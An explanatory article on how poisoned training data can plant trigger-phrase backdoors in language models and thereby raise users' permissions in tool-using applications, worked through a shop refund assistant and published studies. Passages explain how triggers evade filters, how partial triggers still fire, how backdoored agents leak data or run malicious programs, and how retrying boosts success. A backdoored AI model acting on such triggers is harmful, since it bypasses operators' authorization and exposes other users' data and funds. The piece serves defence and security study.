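# Poisoned training data and trigger phrases that raise a user's permissions in language-model applications

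## Language-model applications, permissions and backdoors

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned in training. Companies build applications around these models, such as customer-service assistants, search tools for a firm's documents, and agents that book travel or write software. Many of these applications have permission to read records or move money, and in some, the model's output determines whether a particular user can benefit from those permissions. An attacker can exploit this through poisoning, which is placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. If the poisoned text trains the model to comply whenever a chosen phrase appears, a user who types that phrase may obtain something the application's owner never granted.

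### The path of one request

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that can look up orders and pay refunds. The operator (the company or developer that builds the application and sets its rules) has written a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before whatever the user types. The instructions are to look up an order before discussing it and to refund no more than £50 unless the person asking is a supervisor. A customer then writes that a £40 lamp never arrived.

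The exchange then follows a standard pattern, which OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks into five steps. The application sends the model the messages and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that here names the lookup tool and gives an order number. The application's code runs the lookup. The code then sends the result back to the model along with the earlier messages. The model either writes its answer to the customer or returns another tool call, in this case for the refund, and the cycle repeats. The guide's examples of what a tool might do include account lookups and refunds for lost orders.

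The model has no direct access to the order database or the payment system. It writes a request, and the operator's code carries it out. That code can reject the request first, but only if the operator wrote it to do so. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls conform to the declared format, but it doesn't check who asked for the call, so a refund call with a correctly formatted order number and amount passes for any user.

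The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message all reach the model as text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. The £50 limit is a sentence that the model usually follows, but nothing in the mechanism makes it binding.

Security also depends on whether the model or the application's code fills in a tool's arguments. If the model supplies the customer number to the lookup tool, a wrong number fetches somebody else's order. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in anything the application already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no arguments because the code passes the order number itself. The guide presents this as a way to simplify the model's task, but it is also a security measure because it prevents the model from choosing the wrong order.

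### Authentication, authorization and the confused deputy

Authentication establishes who a user is, usually through a password or a company login. Authorization determines what that user may do, and an authorization check determines whether the user may perform a given action. Logging in to the shop authenticates the customer. The rule that only supervisors may approve refunds above £50 is an authorization rule.

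Anyone can type "I am a supervisor" into a chat window, and the model cannot independently check the claim. The application can check it against the account that logged in. It can put the user's role into the system prompt and leave the model to apply the permission rule, or its code can compare the role with the requested action before running the tool. A trigger phrase is dangerous if the model applies the rule, but if the code does, it rejects the tool call that the phrase produces.

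The damage a bad tool call can do depends on the permissions it runs with. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, applies this principle to language models in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. For example, an assistant that recommends products may need to read one table of a database, but it should not be able to change or delete anything in it.

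Applications often break this principle through their service accounts, which are identities with their own rights that applications use to reach other systems. OWASP gives the example of a tool meant to read the current user's documents that connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. The store receives a request from an account entitled to read the file, with no information about which person prompted it, and returns the file. Agents that act over long periods raise the same problem in a form that standards bodies have not yet settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists among its open questions whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys.

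The underlying weakness is decades old. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the language in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

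The compiler had followed its code exactly. Hardy traced the fault to its having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. His colleagues first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. He came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not send output there.

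A program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy, and the shop's assistant is in the same position when it pays refunds through a service account. The risk is arguably greater for the assistant, because the Tymshare compiler, the original example, could go wrong only through the file name, whereas a language model's output depends on the wording of everything it reads. A jailbreak exploits this with an input that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection exploits it with instructions hidden in text the model reads while in use, such as an incoming email. Neither attack changes the model, whereas a backdoor requires the attacker to alter it before the first user arrives.

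OWASP classes all of these as excessive agency, which covers damaging actions that result from a model's output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The category ranked sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks. OWASP (2026) moved it up to third, in an edition that weighed expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Data and model poisoning is fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. These categories are too broad to show how often anyone has used a poisoned model to gain extra permissions.

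### How a model acquires its behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next fragment of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The later stages are called post-training. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers as the developer would like. In preference training, people or another model compare answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts (for example, by checking whether code passed its tests or a refund went to the right order), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.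 An operator may then fine-tune the model further. All of these stages change the same parameters, and outsiders may have written some of the data for any of them. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* names both pretraining and fine-tuning as targets, and lists authentication bypass among the things a backdoor could lead to.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears when a particular trigger is present and stays hidden otherwise. The trigger is the phrase, string or condition that sets it off, and the triggered behaviour is whatever the attacker has taught the model to do. Three measurements make the definition precise:

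- **Attack success rate**, or P(behaviour | trigger): the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the triggered behaviour occurs.
- **False trigger rate**, or P(behaviour | no trigger): the share of inputs without the trigger on which it occurs anyway.
- **Performance on ordinary tasks**, compared with that of a similar model that nobody has poisoned.

An attacker wants a high attack success rate, a false trigger rate near zero, and ordinary performance that looks unchanged. The attack success rate means little without the false trigger rate, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its assistant and counts any refund above £50 to a customer who is not a supervisor as forbidden. The figures are invented.

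| Measurement | Clean model | Lax model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support questions answered correctly | 91.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| Forbidden refund requested, phrase absent | 0.2% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden refund requested, phrase present | 0.2% | 88% | 95% |

The lax model has no backdoor, although the bottom row alone might suggest one. It gives refunds to nearly everybody, with or without the phrase. The ordinary support questions do not distinguish the three models. In a security test made up of forbidden requests, the lax model fails immediately, but the backdoored model passes because the operator does not know the phrase and so cannot fill in the bottom row.

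Running more tests of the same kind barely helps. Suppose the phrase turned up by chance in one test request out of a million. The backdoored model's overall rate of forbidden refunds would then be

P(behaviour) = P(behaviour | trigger) × P(trigger) + P(behaviour | no trigger) × P(no trigger)

= 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.002 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.002001,

against 0.002 for the clean model. In 10,000 test requests the operator should expect about twenty forbidden refunds from either model, and the chance that the phrase occurs even once is about 1%. A long or odd phrase would be rarer still. An attacker who chose a common word instead would see the behaviour surface in everyday use, where customers and accountants would notice it.

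### The first experiments, on image classifiers

The idea of a backdoor in a neural network developed in work on image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on a private set of test images. A dishonest firm has to meet that target without seeing the test images, while still making the network mislabel any image that contains the trigger.

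Their main demonstration used a detector for American road signs. They copied some of the training images, put a small picture about the size of a Post-it note on the sign in each copy, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and added the copies to the training data. With a yellow square as the trigger, the resulting network scored 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, and classified 90.3% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network made the same mistake.

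Gu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that testing on clean images alone does not expose the attack. The average accuracies support this, but the results for separate classes of sign support it less well. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, while accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who had a network without the backdoor and compared the two class by class might have become suspicious.

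They also tested the trigger on a network without a backdoor. In a variant where the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong label, adding the square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the poisoned network's fell to 1.3%, so most of the effect came from the training. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, they ruled out false triggers by placing the trigger in a corner that was always dark in the original images.

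In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who does not run the training, knows nothing about the model and cannot see the rest of the training data, but can add a few images to it. The attacker wants a face recognition system, of the kind that controls access to buildings and accounts, to identify them as someone with higher privileges. Around 50 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%, which they defined as the probability that the model gives an input containing the trigger the label the attacker chose. They took the word "backdoor" from older security usage, where it means hidden code that, for example, admits anyone who enters a password chosen by the attacker.

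In a face-recognition system, the model performs authentication by identifying the person. A language model more often comes in after login, when the user's identity is known but what that user may do is still undecided. An attack's success is also harder to count with a language model. A face recogniser returns one name from a list, so the attack succeeds if that name is the one the attacker chose. With the shop's assistant, a researcher could count replies that agree to a forbidden refund, tool calls that request one, or payments that leave the account. These totals may differ, because a model can promise a refund without calling the tool, and the operator's code can reject a call that the model has made.

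## What it means for a trigger phrase to raise a user's permissions

A trigger phrase raises a user's permissions when it causes the application to do or show something that the operator's rules deny that user. Someone must have placed text in the model's training data that taught the model to respond to the phrase, and the same request from the same user must normally fail without the phrase. The lax assistant described earlier doesn't meet this definition because it paid forbidden refunds to nearly everyone who asked.

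OWASP recognises this possibility in the data and model poisoning entry of its 2025 list of risks. In one scenario, an attacker plants a trigger that could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution". For a support assistant whose users have already logged in, the equivalent would be an authorization bypass. The entry describes no actual case of such a bypass and doesn't explain how one would work. Its ten recommended measures mostly concern the data and the trained model, such as tracking where data came from, vetting vendors and testing the model with simulated attacks. None of them is a check on the user's rights before a tool call runs. OWASP covers permissions in its entry on excessive agency.

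### A £50 limit and a service account that can pay £5,000

To make the definition exact, suppose the online shop's assistant pays refunds through a service account that can refund up to £5,000 on any order. A customer may claim up to £50, and only on their own orders. Let S be the set of actions the service account can carry out, and U the set of actions the shop allows this customer. Each action includes its details, so "refund £40 on my own order" is in both sets, while "refund £900 on my own order" is only in S. Closing the customer's account is only in U, because the customer can do it on the shop's website but the service account isn't permitted to.

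Without a trigger, the assistant should take only the actions in S ∩ U, which the service account can perform and the customer is allowed to request. If the model is the only check, a successful trigger also gives the customer S − U, the remaining actions that the service account can perform. If the application's code enforces U before it runs a tool call, the customer is limited to S ∩ U whatever the model writes. The table is for a trigger that works every time.

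| Request made with the phrase | In S? | In U? | Model is the only check | Code enforces U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund £40 on own order | Yes | Yes | Paid | Paid |
| Refund £900 on own order | Yes | No | Paid | Rejected |
| Refund £40 on a stranger's order | Yes | No | Paid | Rejected |
| Refund £6,000 on own order | No | No | Payment system rejects it | Rejected |
| Close own account | No | Yes | Assistant cannot do it | Assistant cannot do it |

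A user can gain at most S − U. How much of that they gain depends on what the poisoned text taught the model and how often the trigger works. A low attack success rate protects the shop less than it might seem to, because the user can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, 32 attempts give about an 81% chance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned web text and turned them into agents that run computer commands. Their main results count a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts works.

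The shop can shrink S or enforce U. Cutting the service account's limit to £200 would reduce the most a customer could gain on one call from £4,950 to £150, even if the model were completely compromised. The customer could still make the call twenty times, so the limit also has to cover totals. Writing U into the system prompt neither shrinks S nor enforces U. Matsuoka (2026) argues formally in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that removing rights from an agent reliably shrinks what it can do only if something independent of the model controls every action, and that a permission list the model interprets does not meet that condition.

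Enforcing U in code leaves a smaller problem, because the code can keep a user within S ∩ U only for the part of U that it can test. The shop's real rule is that a customer may claim £50 for a parcel that never arrived, and the code can check the amount and the owner of the order more easily than it can check whether the parcel arrived. If the shop leaves that judgement to the model, the phrase can still get a customer £50 for a lamp they received. A thousand customers doing this would cost the shop £50,000, with no single refund above the limit.

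### Four effects of a trigger

Experiments on backdoors measure different effects, and only some of these amount to a gain in permissions.

A trigger can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists bypassing safety training as one purpose of a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) evaluates five backdoors, one of which makes the model give helpful answers to malicious requests when a one-word trigger appears. For the shop's assistant, the equivalent would be a phrase that makes it stop declining refunds above £50.

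A trigger can also give the user's text the operator's authority. Another backdoor evaluated in *From Poisoned to Aware* overrides the system prompt when a sequence of four short words appears, so the model helps with arbitrary tasks, such as solving maths problems. This could give the user more power than a trigger that only stops the model from refusing requests, because the user can also supply new rules. A customer could type the phrase and add that the refund limit is now £5,000, and the model would treat that sentence as if the shop had written it.

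The third effect is disclosure of reserved information, which requires less than an attack from outside would. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a backdoor to get data out of a system: access to a secret, activation of the trigger, authority to act, a route out, and someone to receive the data. When the user who types the phrase is also the one who wants the data, the assistant's reply is the route out and the user is the recipient. An assistant that can read other customers' orders can therefore leak them without a tool for sending messages.

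Finally, a trigger can make the model issue a tool call that the user is not allowed to make. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into agents for several jobs. One agent ran an operating system, which included adding users and managing their permissions. A trigger in the typed command made that agent download and run a malicious program. On a company server, someone allowed only to ask how many files are in a folder could use such a trigger to run a program of their choosing, if the agent had the rights to run it.

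A trigger phrase can change how the model responds to instructions, by making it stop refusing requests or treat the user as having someone else's authority. The user's effective permissions grow once the model's reply includes information reserved for others or the operator's code carries out a call the user isn't allowed to make.

### Stolen passwords, jailbreaks, prompt injection and unwitting victims

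A customer with a trigger phrase logs in to their own account, whereas someone with a stolen password logs in as another person and gets that person's rights. If a password is stolen, the shop can lock the account, and its records show whose account the thief used. If a customer uses a trigger phrase, there is no password to cancel, and the records show an ordinary customer and a refund by the service account. The phrase might work from any customer's account until the shop replaces the model, blocks the phrase or stops relying on the model's decision.

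A jailbreak can produce the same reply as a trigger, but it exploits a weakness that the model already had. Testing the phrase on a comparable model trained without the poisoned data can help distinguish the two. In tests by Hu and colleagues, clean models never produced the attacker's command, even with the trigger present, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent from the same tasks. An operator who finds a suspicious phrase in the logs could try it on an earlier version of the model or on one from another supplier. If the phrase works on all of them, it is probably a jailbreak. If it works on only one, a backdoor becomes more likely, although models also differ in which jailbreaks they resist.

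Prompt injection is harder to separate from a trigger-phrase attack because people define it in two ways. The narrower definition, used here, covers only hidden instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it more broadly, as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A trigger phrase fits that definition when somebody types it, so an investigator could record a poisoned model as a case of prompt injection. An injected instruction has to contain the attacker's request each time, so deleting a malicious email ends the attack unless the assistant has stored its contents. A trigger can be meaningless because training has already supplied the request, so deleting the message that contains it leaves the backdoor in place. Matsuoka notes that these attacks can leave identical records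 of tool calls but require different evidence to diagnose.

In many published backdoor attacks, the person using the model is the victim. Wang and colleagues distinguish an active attack, in which the attacker types the trigger into somebody else's agent, from a passive one, in which the attacker hides it in a web page or elsewhere in the agent's surroundings. Only the active attack resembles a customer raising their own permissions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) gives an example in which the user is the victim, an online entertainer who performs behind an animated character. The entertainer's assistant has collected personal details over many conversations, and its backdoor sends them to an attacker who wants to expose the entertainer's identity. Hu and colleagues use triggers that occur naturally, such as file paths containing a particular company's name. An employee of that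 company who asks for help with a file can set off the backdoor without knowing it exists, and the attacker never has to contact the agent.

A backdoor phrase that makes an agent run a program could harm an employee who uses it by accident and empower a dishonest one who uses it deliberately. A check on the user's rights stops the dishonest employee from going beyond U, but it can let the harmful action through if the honest employee has the right to run programs.

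### Borderline cases

A trigger phrase that only makes the assistant more cheerful is a backdoor, but it doesn't raise the user's permissions. Neither does one of the five backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware*, whose trigger makes the model produce gibberish. But a change of tone can affect permissions too. Another of the five backdoors comes from training data in which harmless questions contain the trigger and the answers are emphatically agreeable. The model learns to agree when it sees the phrase, and this can carry over to harmful requests. A tester who tried the phrase only on harmless questions would notice the change of tone but could miss the lifted refusals.

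Using a trigger phrase to reveal the system prompt is a disclosure if the operator meant to keep the prompt private. How much the user gains depends on what the prompt contains. A discount code or a supplier's prices would be useful, but the user gains nothing from a refund policy that is also on the shop's website. OWASP's 2025 list includes system prompt leakage as a separate risk, and the 2026 categories listed by SC Media include hidden context exposure. A customer might also learn from the prompt that supervisors can approve larger refunds. That would help them plan a false claim, but they would gain that permission only when the application acted on the claim.

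A promised £900 refund gets the customer nothing without a tool call, unless a clerk reads the conversation and pays because the assistant appears to have approved the refund. In that case, the shop is again relying on the model's output to authorize the payment, but through a clerk instead of code.

A trigger phrase raises a user's permissions when it gives them access reserved for more privileged users. For example, if a medical application answers certain questions only for verified doctors, a trigger that lifts this refusal gives a patient a doctor's access. If a developer trains a model never to tell anyone how to make a particular poison, a trigger that lifts the refusal gives the user something forbidden, but not a right that other users already have. Models deliberately trained to respond to access keys are also different, because an operator who hands out a key has granted the access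 that goes with it.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that poisoned training data can raise a user's permissions in a real application rests on five premises:

1. The attacker's text enters the training data of the model that the application uses.
2. The model learns from that text to connect the phrase with the behaviour.
3. The connection survives later training, and nobody notices it.
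4. A user who knows the phrase can enter it where the model will read it.
5. The application acts on the model's decision without checking that user's rights.

All five have to hold for the same model and the same application. The probability of the whole attack is therefore

P(attack) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where each term is the probability of a premise given the earlier ones. Published success rates cannot simply replace these terms, because they come from different models, triggers and applications. Many experiments also begin with the poisoned text already in the training data, which makes the first term 1 by design. Matsuoka applies similar caution to a larger scenario, in which a hidden rule spread across many agents sets off destructive actions. He found evidence for the separate components but, in sources up to 5 August 2026, no public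 record of the complete chain. Evidence for each step, he argues, makes the whole technically credible without showing that it has happened or how likely it is.

A defender needs to make only one of the attack's premises false, but some ways of doing so protect against more attacks than others. Even if the training data is clean, someone might have planted the same behaviour by editing the model's parameters directly, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* treats as a separate category of backdoor attack. Matsuoka also describes rules planted in an agent's stored memory, which require no change to the model. A check on the user's rights outside the model protects against these other routes too, because it does not depend on why the model produced a forbidden call.

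A backdoor is harder to keep unnoticed when more users know its trigger phrase. Routine tests miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger, as *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) also points out, but the phrase is easiest to hide in everyday use when one person knows it and uses it rarely. An attacker who sells it to a thousand customers earns more, but leaves the operator with records of a thousand conversations in which the same odd words come before a forbidden refund.

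### Who knows the phrase

The person who planted the text knows the phrase and, in the simplest case, types it into the application. In their work on face recognition, Chen and colleagues expected secrecy to stop other people from using the trigger. It could be a particular pair of reading glasses, and a different pair did not work. In language models, inexact versions of a trigger phrase often work too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave models a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence in response to a trigger of five tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. They tried random selections of those tokens on prompts the models had not seen. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with eight billion parameters also responded often, especially to three or more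 tokens. A third model was less susceptible. Some models also responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

A user who misremembers the phrase may therefore still succeed, as may someone who has never heard of it. Each accidental success also gives the operator another chance to notice the backdoor. Attackers can make accidental successes less likely by using a trigger with several required parts, but users then have to know all of them. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers of this kind and reports that poisoning 3% of the training data gave one such attack a 100% success rate on a model with seven billion parameters.

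Other people can also learn the phrase from the poisoned text or from the model. In the most effective design tested by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned documents explain in ordinary prose what the trigger does, so anyone who finds one on the web can read the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger. Across 6,120 outputs from twelve versions of a poisoned model, the training examples that were closely matched most often all contained the trigger. Their method requires control over how the model starts and generates its text, so it is available to someone who has downloaded the model but normally not to a customer in a chat window. But many applications may use the same downloadable model, so a phrase recovered from one copy might work in all of them.

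The person who plants the behaviour may not know the person who benefits from it. Matsuoka makes this point about hidden rules in general and concludes that keeping a trigger secret is not a lasting protection. Operators should plan for the phrase to become known, as they would for any other security flaw.

### Whether a filter or a rewrite would stop it

A chat box accepts almost any text, so entering the phrase is usually easy. Operators can make this harder by replacing free text with menus, but many applications use a language model because customers want to explain things in their own words. The phrase may also reach the model through an uploaded document or a delivery note, and its position may matter little. When Hu and colleagues put a rare string inside a ticket, log or similar block of text attached to a task, their largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in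 32 attempts on 10.5% of the prompts. When they inserted the string on its own at a random point in the same tasks, it did so on 12.5%.

That rare string was a run of ten punctuation marks from East Asian typography. A shop that serves customers in English could remove such characters without inconveniencing anyone. The file paths containing a company's name were much more effective, at 92.7%, and that company could not easily block its own name. Hu and colleagues suggest that triggers of this kind can look harmless enough to get past defences applied when the model is in use. However, natural triggers are less suitable for selling access to selected buyers, because anyone who happens to write one gets the same result.

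A filter can catch some kinds of trigger but not others. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes triggers that range from rare words and ordinary sentences to grammatical structures and references to a particular year or to future events. A filter for strange character sequences could find the rare words but would let through an everyday sentence about a film. Once the operator knows the phrase, a block list will catch exact copies, but the results on partial triggers suggest that a user could drop or change a word to get past the list and still activate the backdoor. The backdoor also remains in the model, so a trigger can still activate it through any route that the filter does not cover.

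Rewriting each message before it reaches the main model would probably be more effective. A second model could restate the customer's request in plain language, which would remove most meaningless strings and change the wording of a fixed sentence. It might also disable triggers based on writing style, which *Lethe* describes as another way to avoid telltale words. A trigger based on meaning would remain, because an accurate restatement preserves the meaning. A user could also hide a phrase in a name, address or order number, since these would have to pass through unchanged. These are inferences from how the triggers work, and an operator would have to test them against the actual model. The restatement also requires an extra model call for every message and can garble honest requests.

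## Models trained to enforce permissions themselves

Some researchers build the same kind of backdoor that an attacker would plant. They train a model to withhold certain answers unless the prompt contains a secret string, which the operator gives to users entitled to those answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed one such system, *SUDOLM*, because ordinary safety training treats all users alike. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about prescription drugs also refuses doctors.

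### How SudoLM works

The model's owner first decides which knowledge is privileged and leaves the rest public. The owner then makes a key by picking ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, which gives a meaningless string that nobody is likely to type by chance. Liu and colleagues say the key is "designed as a backdoor trigger".

Next, the owner assembles training examples, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a public question, the preferred answer is a detailed reply and the rejected one is a refusal. Each privileged question appears twice, once with the key in front, where the detailed reply is preferred, and once without it, where the refusal is preferred. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the model can get both right only by responding to the key.

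The training method is direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that compares the model with a copy saved beforehand. For a privileged question x with the key λ, training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | λ, x) / f₀(y₁ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₂ | λ, x) / f₀(y₂ | λ, x)] ),

where f is the probability the model gives an answer, f₀ is the probability the saved copy gives it, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. L falls as the detailed reply becomes more likely, relative to the refusal, when the key is present. Nothing here compares the key with a stored original, as a password check would. The key is just part of the text that comes before the answer.

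In use, the key goes into the system prompt. When Liu and colleagues put it in the user's message, a fine-tuned model responded as if it were a mixture of languages to be deciphered. They do not report whether the finished model would accept the key from a user's message, which is where a customer would have to type a planted phrase.

### How well the key controls access

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on three of Meta's Llama models. In the first task, the privileged questions came from about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, and the public questions were about anything except medicine. In the second, they taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and then restricted access to the facts about 20 of them.

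Accuracy was at least 99.7% on the medical task and between 94.8% and 98.1% on the author task. These averages include many public questions, which any helpful model would answer. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the separate error rates below.

| Model | Medical: answered without the key | Medical: wrongly refused | Authors: answered without the key | Authors: wrongly refused |
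|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.5% | 0% | 11% | 4.7% |

The medical task is easier because the model only has to recognise a topic. In the authors task, the locked facts look like the public ones, just as one customer's order looks like another's. Two of the three models revealed more than a tenth of the locked facts to users without the key.

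To simulate guessing, Liu and colleagues generated ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). Every model refused every privileged question, so Liu and colleagues concluded that SudoLM requires an exact match. The test does not establish that, because a random string shares almost nothing with the real key, and they report no trials with one token missing or two tokens swapped. The perfect refusal rate is also hard to reconcile with the leaks in the authors task when no key was present.

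The mechanism and the measurements are the same as in the attack. The rate at which the model answers with the key is the attack success rate, and the rate at which it answers without the key is the false trigger rate. The difference is who chose the string and who knows about it. An operator who made the key can test what it does, but the model could also respond to a planted key, which tests with the official key would not reveal.

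Later work has made design changes relevant to these weaknesses. *Locket* (2025), a paper on selling access to premium model features, reports that earlier password-locking techniques unlocked a feature when given the right password but harmed the model's other features. None had been shown to lock several features at once. *Locket* also treats guessing a credential, extracting it from the model and sharing it with others as attacks that a lock should withstand.

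*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) does not require users to hold a secret. The service authenticates the user, and then a small model rewrites the question. The less common tokens are split randomly into two halves, and the small model favours one half for experts and the other for laypeople. The main model learns to answer questions written in the experts' vocabulary and to refuse restricted questions written in the laypeople's. Because the service rewrites every question, a user who learned the split could not easily exploit it. GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of laypeople's restricted questions on all six medical and legal test sets, although it refused 15% of experts' questions on one legal set. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused only 64% of laypeople's questions on a medical set it had not trained on.

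### A learned phrase compared with a credential

A credential is something a user presents to prove a right to access, such as a password or an access card. A good one belongs to one person, and the operator can cancel it without affecting anyone else's access. It is hard to guess, works only when it matches exactly, and leaves a record of who used it.

SudoLM's key is shared by a group of users. If the online shop gave its 40 supervisors a phrase that unlocked large refunds, the model could not tell one supervisor from another, or a supervisor from a customer who had overheard the phrase. When one supervisor left, the shop would have to train the model to accept a new phrase, check that the old one no longer worked, and give the new one to the other 39. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key is fixed and allows only two levels of access, and they warn about leaks.

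The key is hard to guess only if the model requires an exact match. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys, far too many to try. A password check in ordinary code rejects a partly correct password, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can set off a backdoor. If a model reacted to any one of its key's ten tokens, somebody trying single tokens at random would need about 3,200 attempts on average.

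The application can log every conversation, but if people share a trigger phrase, the log shows only that someone used it. The log also contains the phrase, so anyone who can read the log can use the phrase. Password systems avoid this exposure by storing passwords in a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse.

The shop could fix several of these faults by keeping the phrase on its server and adding it to the system prompt after a supervisor logs in. It could then cancel one supervisor's access and record each use by name. The login would be the credential, and the phrase would only signal to the model that the login succeeded. Saha and colleagues' design works this way, so a stolen expert login would still unlock the restricted answers. The shop would still depend on the model to refuse when the phrase is absent.

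### How reliably models apply role rules

A model can also apply permission rules without a secret string if the application supplies the user's role. The results show how reliable the model's decisions are before anyone tampers with it.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on database questions from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, in which a model turns a question in English into SQL, the usual language for database queries. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that could see only a few harmless tables. A program then worked out the right decision for every question by checking whether the role could see the tables and columns involved.

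They compared three designs. In the first, a single model reads the question and the access policy and either writes the query or refuses. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. The third fine-tunes a model on examples of correct decisions. Their main score, F1, combines the share of refusals that were correct (precision) with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused (recall). On Spider, adding the separate check raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 and Mistral 7B's from 0.60 to 0.87. The score depended heavily on which model did the checking. When Mistral checked its own queries, it scored only 0.66, and about half of its refusals blocked requests that the policy allowed. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's score to 0.93 on Spider, but the same fine-tuned model scored 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not been trained on.

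Longer policies made all three designs less reliable. The table gives the published rate of wrongful permits on BIRD, with the rate implied by the published recall in brackets.

| Design | Short policy (about 2,700 characters) | Medium (about 8,000) | Long (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT model, shown examples | 12.8% (8.2%) | 22.8% (11.8%) | 19.2% (31.3%) |
| GPT model with a separate check | 5.5% (5.0%) | 17.3% (5.7%) | 33.0% (2.6%) |
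| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 8.0% (10.0%) | 20.0% (19.0%) | 40.0% (52.5%) |

The two rates should agree, but they are far apart for the separate check on long policies. If the recall is right, the checker let through very few forbidden requests and mostly made the opposite mistake of refusing permitted ones, since 47% of its refusals were wrong. If the published permit rate is right, it let through a third of the forbidden requests. Either way, an operator with a long policy would have trouble relying on the checker.

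Some errors would matter more in a live application than their effect on a score suggests. Mistral sometimes wrote that it was denying access but wrote the forbidden query anyway. An application that ran any query it found in the output would have returned the data.

The separate check offers partial protection against trigger phrases, an advantage these scores do not measure. The checker receives the query, the user's identity and the policy, but not the user's question, so a phrase typed into the question would reach it only if the first model copied the phrase into the query, for instance as a name to search for. An attacker would therefore find it harder to control both models with one phrase.

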